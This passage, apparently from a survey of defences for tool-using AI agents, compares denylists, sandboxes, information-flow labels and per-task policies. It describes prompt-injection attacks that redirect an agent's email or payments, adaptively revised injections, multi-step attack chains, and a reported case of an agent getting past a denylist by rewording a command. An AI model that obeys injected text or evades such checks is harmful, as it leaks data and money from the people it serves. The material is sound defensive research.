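The most thorough of these incomplete lists blocks only 22 more commands for displaying a file than the least thorough. An author would need to add 180 commands on average, and up to 603, to close a list's gaps for every operation it targets.

These counts are best treated as approximate. The comparison of multi-purpose and single-purpose commands covers 144 commands, fewer than the 217 for displaying files alone, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The repair count may include different uses of the same command as separate entries.

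Running ShellSieve to find the missing commands cost $25. Blocking them is harder because most have ordinary uses. If the administrator blocks every command that can display a file, the office agent can hardly use the shell. The administrator could instead block only commands that name a protected file, but a program can open a file that the command doesn't name. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's deny rules for files don't apply to a script that opens the file itself. The denylist also goes out of date whenever someone installs a new program.

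### Keeping the list for common mistakes

An incomplete denylist can still be worth having. Anthropic describes a deny rule for a shell command as covering the form that Claude usually produces. An agent that has misunderstood its task has no reason to avoid that form, so a short list of common destructive commands probably prevents many accidents, with almost no downside. Chen and Lin's data can't show how many, because the study gives equal weight to commands that agents use every day and commands they never use.

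Agents sometimes get past a rule without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that the agent started a forbidden program by writing the command slightly differently. This is a single anecdote, and the user didn't know how to reproduce it. Developers can block such a variation once they know about it, but each fix covers only one more way of writing a command.

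Some vendors have removed or deprecated their simplest denylists. The security vendor Backslash Security reports that Cursor removed its denylist after Backslash showed how easy it was to bypass. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, a page in the Gemini CLI manual, marks the agent's old setting for blocking commands as deprecated and directs users to a newer policy engine. The new engine's shortcuts for shell rules still match the beginning of a command or a pattern in its text, so rules that use them have the same weakness.

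### Denying by default

Security engineers have recommended allowlists over denylists since the 1970s, under the name "fail-safe defaults". The main argument is that when an allowlist omits a command the agent needs, the agent can't do some useful task and the user soon notices, whereas a denylist that omits a harmful command appears to work until that command does harm.

An allowlist limits what the agent can do. One of Google's sample configurations permits a version control program and a package installer but blocks the command that lists the files in a folder, because that command isn't on the list. A coding agent needs many such commands, so its user must keep adding them to the list or approve them one at a time. Both practices weaken the protection, since users tend to write broad allow rules and approve nearly every prompt.

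Multi-purpose commands are also a problem for allowlists, because when a user allows a command for one purpose, the agent can usually use it for the others. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* cautions that a match with an approval rule does not prove that a command's effects are safe. An allowlist also depends on the harness interpreting commands correctly. NIST's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that an attacker could make Cursor versions before 1.3 run commands outside the user's allowlist without approval. Even a perfect allowlist can't enforce a policy about the order of calls, as the refund proof showed.

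Default deny therefore works best when the job is narrow. The office agent may need `run_shell` for only three or four routine tasks. The administrator could replace it with a separate tool for each task, none accepting free-form commands, and the agent would lose little. Removing the shell from a coding agent is harder, because its users can't predict which commands a project will require.

### Enforcing the rule where the effect occurs

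A program normally has to go through the operating system's kernel to delete a file, whatever command text started it. One rule in the kernel can therefore replace a long list of denied commands. Sandboxes for coding agents work this way. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* presents approvals and sandboxing as separate layers, with the sandbox still restricting a command after the user approves it.

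A sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. According to a guide for Claude Code users at the University of Vermont, the sandbox restricts shell commands and every program they start, but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files. Claude Code's permission rules govern that tool, so an administrator who wants to protect a file needs both the sandbox and the permission rules.

Ordinary sandboxes also can't express many of the policies that projects care about. They control access to files and networks, but a project may want to forbid committing code until the tests have passed. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and found 1,361 policies in them. About 29% of the policies concern a single event, such as deleting a file or running a command. Another 16% require memory because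 they depend on the order of events or on where data came from, and 81% of the projects have at least one policy of this kind. The rest concern the contents of files (38%) or matters such as reasoning and style (17%).

ActPlane loads its rules into the Linux kernel and checks them when a program starts, opens or changes a file, or connects to a network. It labels programs and files and passes the labels on as data moves, so a rule can stop a program that has read a password file from connecting to an outside address. It can also record that the tests passed and track whether the code has changed since. When a rule matches, ActPlane blocks the action, stops the program or only sends a warning. The agent receives a message explaining which rule applied and how to comply.

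Each policy must be translated into concrete rules, because a policy like "Run the tests" doesn't specify which command runs them. Zheng and colleagues have a language model read the project and write the rules. The agent can add restrictions while it works, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

The ActPlane evaluation used 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces. Two complied with the rule but came close to breaking it, and three broke it, one through an ordinary tool call, one through a script and one through a file that looked harmless. This gave 114 violating and 76 compliant traces. The evaluation compared ActPlane with three checks that work on tool calls: a language model that judges each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, an existing system for information-flow control. It also tested ActPlane without its explanatory messages.

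ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the three alternatives. The table shows how often the agent eventually complied after a violation and how often a system wrongly intervened in a compliant trace.

| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
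| ActPlane without messages | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's false-alarm rate was 24%, compared with 32% to 37% for the alternatives. In 17 of the 18 false alarms, the language model had written too broad a rule. A 24% rate would be hard to tolerate in ordinary use, but the rate there is probably lower, because the test traces were deliberately close to the limit of what was allowed.

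The messages made a large difference. Without them, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent then complied in fewer than a third of those cases, because it got a bare error with no indication of what to do instead. False alarms nearly disappeared, perhaps because many of ActPlane's rules only send a warning, which has no effect when the agent can't read it.

Zheng and colleagues tested their system, ActPlane, on a benchmark they had built to expose the weakness ActPlane addresses. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect, through a script or a harmless-looking file. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, so ActPlane's advantage in practice depends on how often agents break rules indirectly, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The same language model drove the tested agent and graded the outcomes. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen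 grades, as well as those the grader had marked as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. A repetition with a different model gave the same ranking. An independent test with violations from real use would be more convincing.

ActPlane slowed execution only slightly, adding 1.9% to the running time of a typical agent workload and at most 8.4% to that of a demanding software build.

Some of ActPlane's rules still depend on program names. A rule against committing code before the tests pass identifies the version-control program by name, so it doesn't match another program that does the same job. The kernel can still check which files the other program changes and which addresses it contacts. Rules about files and addresses are therefore more reliable than rules about programs, and are the better choice where the policy allows.

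Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from a safety benchmark. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The benchmark's tasks ask for the harmful action, and the model that wrote the rules read each task description beforehand. An administrator would have less warning of a hidden attack. In the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane didn't stop, the harm was in a chat message, in the content of a file, or in a change inside another service, such as an upload to a file server.

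## Experiments on actions steered by data the agent reads

An operating system can stop any program from deleting a folder, but it can't check whether an email is going to the right person. Whether the recipient is right may depend on where the agent got the address. Attackers exploit this with indirect prompt injection, in which they plant text in data the agent reads to change a later call to a permitted tool.

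### One call, two origins

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email a customer, Ms Okafor, the text of her contract and the delivery date the courier sent. The agent opens the contract with `read_file`, finds her address with `query_customers`, looks for the courier's message with `read_mail`, and then calls `send_mail`.

An attacker has sent the firm a message that appears to come from the courier. It gives a delivery date and falsely claims that Ms Okafor has a new email address, which belongs to the attacker. The model receives this message in the same stream of text as the employee's request. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the model accepts the claim, it sends the contract to the attacker.

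None of the firm's four deny rules matches this call. As in the refund proof, no better rule that checks one call at a time would help, because a correct call could be identical. If Ms Okafor had moved to that address and the customer database listed it, the agent should send the same text to the same place.

Norm Hardy described this pattern in 1988 and named it "the confused deputy". His example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote billing records that the user had no right to change. The office agent is in the same position when it uses the firm's permission to send mail but takes the recipient from a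 stranger. Hardy's remedy was to require whoever names a file to also supply the permission to write to it.

### Four ways to misdirect an agent

Injected text can affect different parts of a tool call, and a check needs different information in each case.

| Form | Office-agent case | What a check would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The employee wants a summary of the inbox, but the agent also sends an email that one message asked for. | What the user's task requires |
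| Wrong argument | The agent sends the contract to the attacker's address. | Where the address came from |
| Wrong content | The agent writes to Ms Okafor as asked, but gives a false delivery date. | Whether the content is accurate |
| Misleading tool description | An outside translation tool's description tells the agent to include the customer's full record with every request. | Whether the tool's supplier is honest |

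The wrong-content form may involve no improper call. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the agent always recommend that hotel. The agent searches for hotels and reports back, as the user asked.

The model receives tool descriptions before it reads any message, and most of the defences below rely on those descriptions being trustworthy. Attackers can also plant text in a plugin or in the agent's stored memory, where it may affect later sessions.

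### AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In each case, the researchers place an injection in data the agent will read. A program then checks the final state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the attacker achieved their goal.

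GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, carried out the attacker's goal 47.7% of the time when the injected message addressed both the model and the user by name. A wrong guess at either name roughly halved the rate. On the Slack tasks, where attackers controlled much of the text that the agent read, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. Without any attack, the agents of the time solved less than 66% of the tasks, and for most, that share fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

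One defence tested in AgentDojo cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. Before the model reads any outside data, it picks the tools it needs for the user's request, and the harness withholds the rest. This works well against the wrong-tool form, where the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. It can't help when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, which was true of only 17% of the cases. AgentDojo is therefore mostly a test of the wrong-tool form, and a defence can score well on it while doing little to stop attacks that pass wrong arguments to tools the task needs.

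The attacks were also weak by current standards. The one Debenedetti and colleagues call adaptive only chose the best of four fixed messages for each case, but even that raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

### Newer tests

Agents that work through a terminal read many kinds of outside text, including instruction files, settings and program output. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted injections in such places across 40 tasks, using 56 attack scenarios and 19 models. The models range from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average across them does not represent the current frontier.

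*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 frontier models. To succeed, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites. They tried each one unchanged, then had a program revise it. After each failure, the program received a report of the agent's actions and the parts of the attacker's goal that were unmet, then rewrote the injection and tried again.

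| Test | Attack success | How far the attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o | 47.7% | Fixed message |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 19.6% on average, 3.2% to 41.9% by model | Prepared templates |
| He and Zharmagambetov | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model | People averaged almost 600 attempts each |
| Chen and colleagues, as found | A few percent of tasks | None |
| Chen and colleagues, revised | 78.8% on average, up to 95.4% | A program revised each attack against the target agent |

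The competition's low success rates are per attempt, and an attacker may need only one success. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 0.5% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance, 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

The jump from a few percent to 78.8% is the best evidence that tests with fixed attacks overstate an agent's security. But the revising program could run the target agent repeatedly, reset it after each failure and examine what went wrong, which many attackers can't do. An attacker who can buy or download the same agent can do much of this in private, but one targeting a firm's custom agent may get only a few tries.

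Companies that develop models also commission such tests, but their figures are hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used an attacker model trained on various known techniques. Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs, inserted an injection at a point an outsider could plausibly reach, and let the tested model continue from there. The report warns that a model may behave oddly when it continues another model's run, and that the attacker model had trained against Claude models, which could make it more effective against them. Each attack had to succeed within a single turn, so the test leaves out attacks that need several steps.

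Chen and colleagues also found models that recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while doing a task. Using a model as a separate detector can produce false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring general model they tested, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they had trained for the purpose wrongly flagged 1% to 7%.

### What share a denylist would match

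Nobody appears to have measured what share of the harmful calls in these tests an ordinary denylist would match, and the share probably varies a great deal. Typical goals in AgentDojo are to send a security code to an outsider or to transfer money, so a denylist would have to name the attacker's address or account, or ban a tool that other tasks need. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks create administrator accounts or change the file that controls who can log in, and some of their success checks search for characteristic shell commands. A denylist could match some of these, subject to the gaps in wording that Chen and Lin found. An attack in *BrowseSafe++* may succeed just by changing the agent's answer, which leaves no harmful call to match. The competition included agents that operate a computer's screen, and a mouse click contains almost no text for a rule to inspect.

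The closest available measurement is in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers that compares their own system with a simple allowlist. For each task, a model read the user's request and listed the tools the agent could use. The researchers then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The allowlists blocked 83% to 87% of 949 attacks from AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote the lists, and 32% of 212 attacks built on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks.

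The gap arises because Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at the tools and data that each task uses. An allowlist of tool names can't stop the agent from passing a wrong argument to an allowed tool. A fixed denylist would probably block fewer attacks than these allowlists on both benchmarks, because it can't block any tool that some task might need. It could block more only where it names a specific bad argument, such as a known attacker's address.

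### Labels that travel with the data

The obvious remedy is to record where each piece of data came from, as information-flow control does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this.

FIDES gives each item an integrity label, which is either $\mathbf{T}$ for trusted or $\mathbf{U}$ for untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new item gets the label

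$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where $\sqcup$, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted and untrusted data join to untrusted. For readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. Ms Okafor and the staff may read her contract, but only the staff may read the firm's notes on its profit margin. An email that draws on both has only the staff as permitted readers, so a policy can stop the agent from sending it to Ms Okafor.

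Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with that tool's policy. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy for sending messages that requires both the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows untrusted data in the body.

Anything a model writes may reflect anything it has read, so once the model has read the courier's message, the harness must treat all its later output as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the message from the model that plans the task. The harness stores the message in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and extracts the delivery date into another variable, also untrusted. The planning model writes the email with the second variable's name in place of the date, and the harness inserts the date just before sending.

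The table applies this policy to three versions of the task.

| What the agent does | Decision | Recipient | Body | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the address from the customer database and keeps the courier's message in a variable | **T** | **T** | **U** | Allow |
| Has the second model take the address from the message | **T** | **U** | **U** | Block |
| Lets the planning model read the message, then uses the address from the database | **U** | **U** | **U** | Block |

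In the second version, the labels stop the attack. In the third, they also stop a correct email, because the harness can't verify that the message had no influence. The email in the first version goes through even if the delivery date is false, so the wrong-content form of the attack is still possible. The administrator could also require the email's body to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't pass on the courier's date.

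A related system, CaMeL, is stricter about planning than FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. Both systems add checks that a sandbox lacks. If a sandbox permits email, an attacker can still have the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each call by the origin of its data, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025).

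Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a fixed attack. A basic GPT-4o agent carried out 152 injections, while FIDES carried out 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The basic agent also carried out none when it had labels and policy checks, so the checks provided the security, and FIDES's variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks.

The count of zero successful attacks needs two qualifications. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks in advance, whereas an administrator has to guess which fields an attacker might use. They also reviewed the cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks and excluded some, including Slack messages that their policy permitted and attacks that only altered text. The permitted messages contained no links, which are riskier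 because some chat programs automatically fetch linked pages for previews. If the labels are correct, the result is strong evidence that the defense keeps attackers from making the agent use the wrong tool or recipient, but not that it keeps them from altering content.

FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of calls. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that leaked a secret by choosing one free slot over another, and that assistant could pass FIDES's checks.

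### A policy written before the agent reads anything

Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built, doesn't need labels. Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. If an allowlist includes both tools, a hijacked agent can send any amount to anyone. Fixed limits on the arguments don't help, because nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent looks at the transactions.

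Before the agent starts, Sapien has a separate model write a policy for this one task. That model receives only the user's request and the documentation of the tools, so an attacker who controls an email or a payment note can't influence it. In simplified form, the policy for the refund is:

`list_transactions@t . send_money(recipient=p, amount=q)`

The dot means "followed by", and `@t` stores the result of the first call. `p` and `q` are short programs that compare the proposed recipient and amount with last week's entries in `t`. If the agent tries to send money before getting the list, Sapien blocks the call. Once the list has arrived, Sapien allows one payment that passes both checks, and then no further calls. Hidden instructions in a payment note may still change what the agent attempts, but they can't change the checks.

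Like the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, Sapien keeps a record of earlier calls. Unlike that monitor, it generates new rules for every request and checks arguments against recorded results. Because it blocks anything outside the task, it can also stop some mistakes that involve no attacker. Tiffany and colleagues contrast this with information-flow systems, which allow any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced.

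Some requests are too open-ended for a policy written in advance. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits only fetching the list, then has a policy written for the tasks on it. This is reasonable when the user controls the list, but an attacker who can edit the list can also influence the policy. Ambiguous requests are also vulnerable. When a refund request could refer to either of two people who sent money last week, Sapien permits a refund to either, so an attacker could become eligible by sending a small payment.

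In the test of a fully hijacked agent, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of the AgentDojo attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for the allowlists. On the full Toolathlon set, it blocked 65%, compared with 32% for the allowlists. These figures are conservative because the researchers assumed that the attacker could fool every check that relies on a model reading untrusted text. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent wrote, such as a message or a file. For example, a program can check that a summary goes to the right person, but it can't check that the summary is faithful to its source.

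### What these defences cost

Labels reduce the number of tasks an agent can finish, mostly because untrusted labels spread. For Costa and colleagues' experiment, the table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
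| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the basic agent, a single untrusted chat message restricts everything the agent does afterward, and it completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks. Hiding the data in variables recovered part of the loss. Better models handle the variables more reliably, and OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. Some losses would remain even with a perfect model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the same behavior a prompt injection relies on.

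*AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences on 60 open-ended tasks in which outside content includes helpful instructions as well as malicious ones. Almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. A benchmark in which every outside instruction is malicious would hide this overblocking, since a defence could score well by ignoring all outside instructions.

The agent can complete some of the lost tasks if a person helps. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES so that the agent can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each later action. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. On AgentDojo, this cut the number of requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve, and they did not test any attacks. If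 a user vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction, the agent will trust that instruction. Anthropic's study of permission prompts gives little reason to expect that users will read the data carefully before approving it.

Sapien causes fewer task failures but adds delay. Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy. Some tasks failed because the policy's author couldn't look at the data. In one case, a rule was written for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without it. On Toolathlon, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

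Somebody also has to supply the labels. The FIDES researchers wrote code around the tools to label each field of their output. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, regard this effort as a main obstacle to information-flow control, because labels tend to be either laborious to write or unreliable when software infers them. They argue that the labels are worth having even without an attacker. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because of the user's medical appointment and mentions the appointment in an email to colleagues. A rule that only attendees may see an event's details would stop that email.

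Doshi and colleagues propose that suppliers declare the labels as part of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Suppliers would state what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. This would save administrators much of the work, but a dishonest supplier could falsify the labels as easily as a tool's description. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only tools from suppliers they trust or require independent certification of the labels.

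## Experiments on permitted steps that add up to harm

A user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive has the same content. Later the user says the disk is nearly full and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files. Each request is ordinary housekeeping, but after the last one no copy of the application remains.

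*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce attacks that spread a harmful plan over several tool calls. The attacker is the user, or someone with access to the user's account, so defences against prompt injection offer little protection. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's instructions, and Sapien writes its policy from them.

### The STAC benchmark

Li and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2025 and have since added experiments. They had a language model propose chains of two to six tool calls and required every call except the last to look harmless. They ran each chain in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, and revised or dropped the ones that failed. This left 483 chains that an agent can carry out.

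The agent under test starts with a fabricated conversation history in which it has already made every call but the last. The attacker then has up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call. GPT-4.1 judges whether the attack succeeded.

Across eight agents, the attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time on the first message and 91.2% by the third. Seven agents ended above 90%. Magistral Small reached only 77.8%, mainly because it sometimes failed to complete the task. No agent explicitly refused more than 4% of the time.

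Two assumptions favour the attacker, who knows all the tools and data in the environment and can insert a false history into the conversation. Li and colleagues argue that this is realistic for an insider or someone with a stolen account, and that some agent software accepts earlier messages as context. They also tested a weaker attacker on real file and browser tools. This attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover everything else, and succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases on a small set of 32 tasks.

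The chain also matters less than the headline figure suggests, because most of the attacks tested without one still got past the model. In 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues had the attacker ask for the harmful result in a single message, with no history. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, and part of the difference may come from the full attack's extra messages.

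### Defence prompts and newer tests

Li and colleagues tested several defences that add instructions to the agent's system prompt. Their own prompt instructs the model to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call. On GPT-4.1, it cut the attack success rate on the attacker's first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, the largest drop for any defence. But the attacker adapts to each refusal, and by the third message the rate was 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without a defence. ToolShield, an existing method that draws guidelines from earlier attacks in the same environments, had a higher rate on the first message, at 68.5%, but a lower one by the third, at 78.1%.

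An attacker that knew the exact wording of a defence prompt did 7 to 10 points worse than one that didn't. It tried to argue its way around the defence instead of relying on the flow of the conversation, which made the model more likely to refuse.

The benchmark contains only attacks, so it can't measure how much legitimate work these prompts would block. Each figure comes from a single run. The same model designed the attacks and judged the results, without human validation.

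All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 644 test cases in 28 environments. One of its five attack types extends STAC by letting the attacker refine each message when progress stalls. Others gradually shift the agent's goal or plant false preferences in its stored memory. Jiang and colleagues report that the agents they tested remain highly susceptible, and that defences designed for single-turn attacks don't reliably stop longer ones.

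A guardrail that keeps track of earlier steps may do better. Li and colleagues mention one called MAGE, whose developers report that it made STAC attacks succeed much less often. But that test replayed fixed chains, so the attacker could not adapt to the guardrail.

### Would a rule about the last call be enough?

STAC measures whether a model goes along with an attack when no guardrail checks its calls. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary safeguards would miss these attacks because they judge each call in isolation. That doesn't follow from their results, because the last call in each chain is harmful by design. For example, a rule against deleting many files at once could stop the loss of the patent application.

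*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* partially tests this by replaying recorded runs from STAC and AgentDojo through a monitor, without running any agent. The monitor has five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. It matches tools to these types by keywords in their names.

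| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

History has almost no effect on the results of these history-based rules, because none of the AgentDojo runs and only six of the STAC chains contain an approval. A rule that blocks payments without an approval therefore blocks nearly all payments, and a list of keywords would produce the same results, according to the study.

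On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying money is both the attacker's goal and the agent's job. On R-Judge, a separate collection of safe and unsafe agent records, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe R-Judge records are harmful because of their text content, which these rules can't assess.

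STAC's success rates are therefore poor evidence that a denylist would miss such attacks. A crude five-rule list of risky tool types would have matched the last call in about 72% of the chains. The other 136 chains end in actions that those rules don't cover, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar, but a longer list could include them.

The study doesn't show that sequence gaps are unimportant, though. A rule that flags every payment, like one that blocks all refunds, also blocks harmless work. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how much.

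A better test would pair each harmful chain with a harmless one that ends in the same call. In the harmless version of the patent example, the agent would delete the same ZIP files while the original document still existed. As with the two refunds, only a rule that uses the history of the agent's actions could do well on both chains.

### Adding history to the rules

The same study tested two rules that use a run's history. One flags a bank transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the run as a party in the account records. Compared with flagging transfers by type alone, this rule reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but false alarms fell for 20 of the 22 models in AgentDojo's records and rose for none. A similar rule for email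 recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

Even 24.0% is too high for automatic blocking in most settings. It is still an improvement, which comes from using information that a single call doesn't contain.

However, an attacker may be able to falsify the history. When the researchers planted one line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. The stricter rule would still fail if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

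The recordings lack approvals partly because of how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never has a chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policies require confirmation, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench has no attacks. A benchmark with both attacks and approvals would test rules about history much better.

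### Violations that depend on facts the agent can't see

A complete record of an agent's run isn't always enough to detect a policy violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. But the sheet contains guidance on pay, which company policy restricts to management and human resources. Nothing in the request, the file names or the tool results reveals this.

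Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of such cases. It has 60 cases in which the obvious action violates a policy and 60 similar cases in which it doesn't. The violations fall into eight categories, including sending material to a contact who has left a partner firm and deleting an email thread that belongs to an ongoing legal matter. The users are honest, and there is no attacker.

The tests covered two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and three from OpenAI: GPT-5.4, its smaller "nano" version, and GPT-5 mini. All five are newer than the models in STAC. Each model violated the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, since the models lacked the facts they needed. The system prompt also included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rates.

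Most of these cases reflect a lack of information about the organisation, not a problem with the order of calls, but one category does depend on order. In one of its cases, the agent reads an overview that partners may see, then a confidential financial report, and then emails an outside partner a summary of both. The agent may read both documents and write to the partner, but it may not pass on the report. The five models committed a violation in 34 of the 35 runs in this category. FIDES's labels could stop such an email if the report had the correct label.

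Wu and Gong compared three remedies. Adding the company's general policies to the system prompt cut violations in the risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122, but the number remaining ranged from 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. A filter that searched outgoing content for signs of sensitive material caught 122 of the 304 violations that human reviewers found across all the cases, and raised five false alarms.

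The third remedy, Sentinel, keeps the missing facts in a database of the organisation's contacts, documents, projects and groups, including who may see each document. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a temporary copy of the database and checks the outcome against seven rules. One rule requires every recipient to be an active contact, and another limits where information may go. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

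Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations and raised five false alarms in 295 harmless runs. Ten of the 37 violations it missed led to a request for clarification, which Wu and Gong don't count as a catch. The paper is inconsistent about whether a needless request for clarification counts as a false alarm, so Sentinel may have interrupted users in more than five of the harmless runs.

These results also depend on the database being complete and correct. In a separate test, Wu and Gong removed records at random. Sentinel caught every designed violation with the full database, but only 87% on average with a tenth of the records missing and 52% with half missing. Without the labels that separate internal from external people and documents, it caught 40%. Wu and Gong wrote both the rules and the test cases, so an independent set of cases might reveal more gaps.

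### Four mechanisms in ordinary workflows

In other cases the run as a whole contains all the necessary facts, but no single step does. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen without an attacker. Its examples come mostly from insurance, where several agents may process an application before a person or a rule decides the outcome.

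| Mechanism | Example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Policy requires a referral when an application has three or more exceptions. It arrives with four, but earlier steps dismiss three, so the final check counts one. | Count again from the original evidence |
| Threshold laundering | An account has $210,000 in past losses and passes a check with a limit of $250,000. A later document adds $75,000, and nothing repeats the check. | Repeat the check on the final amount |
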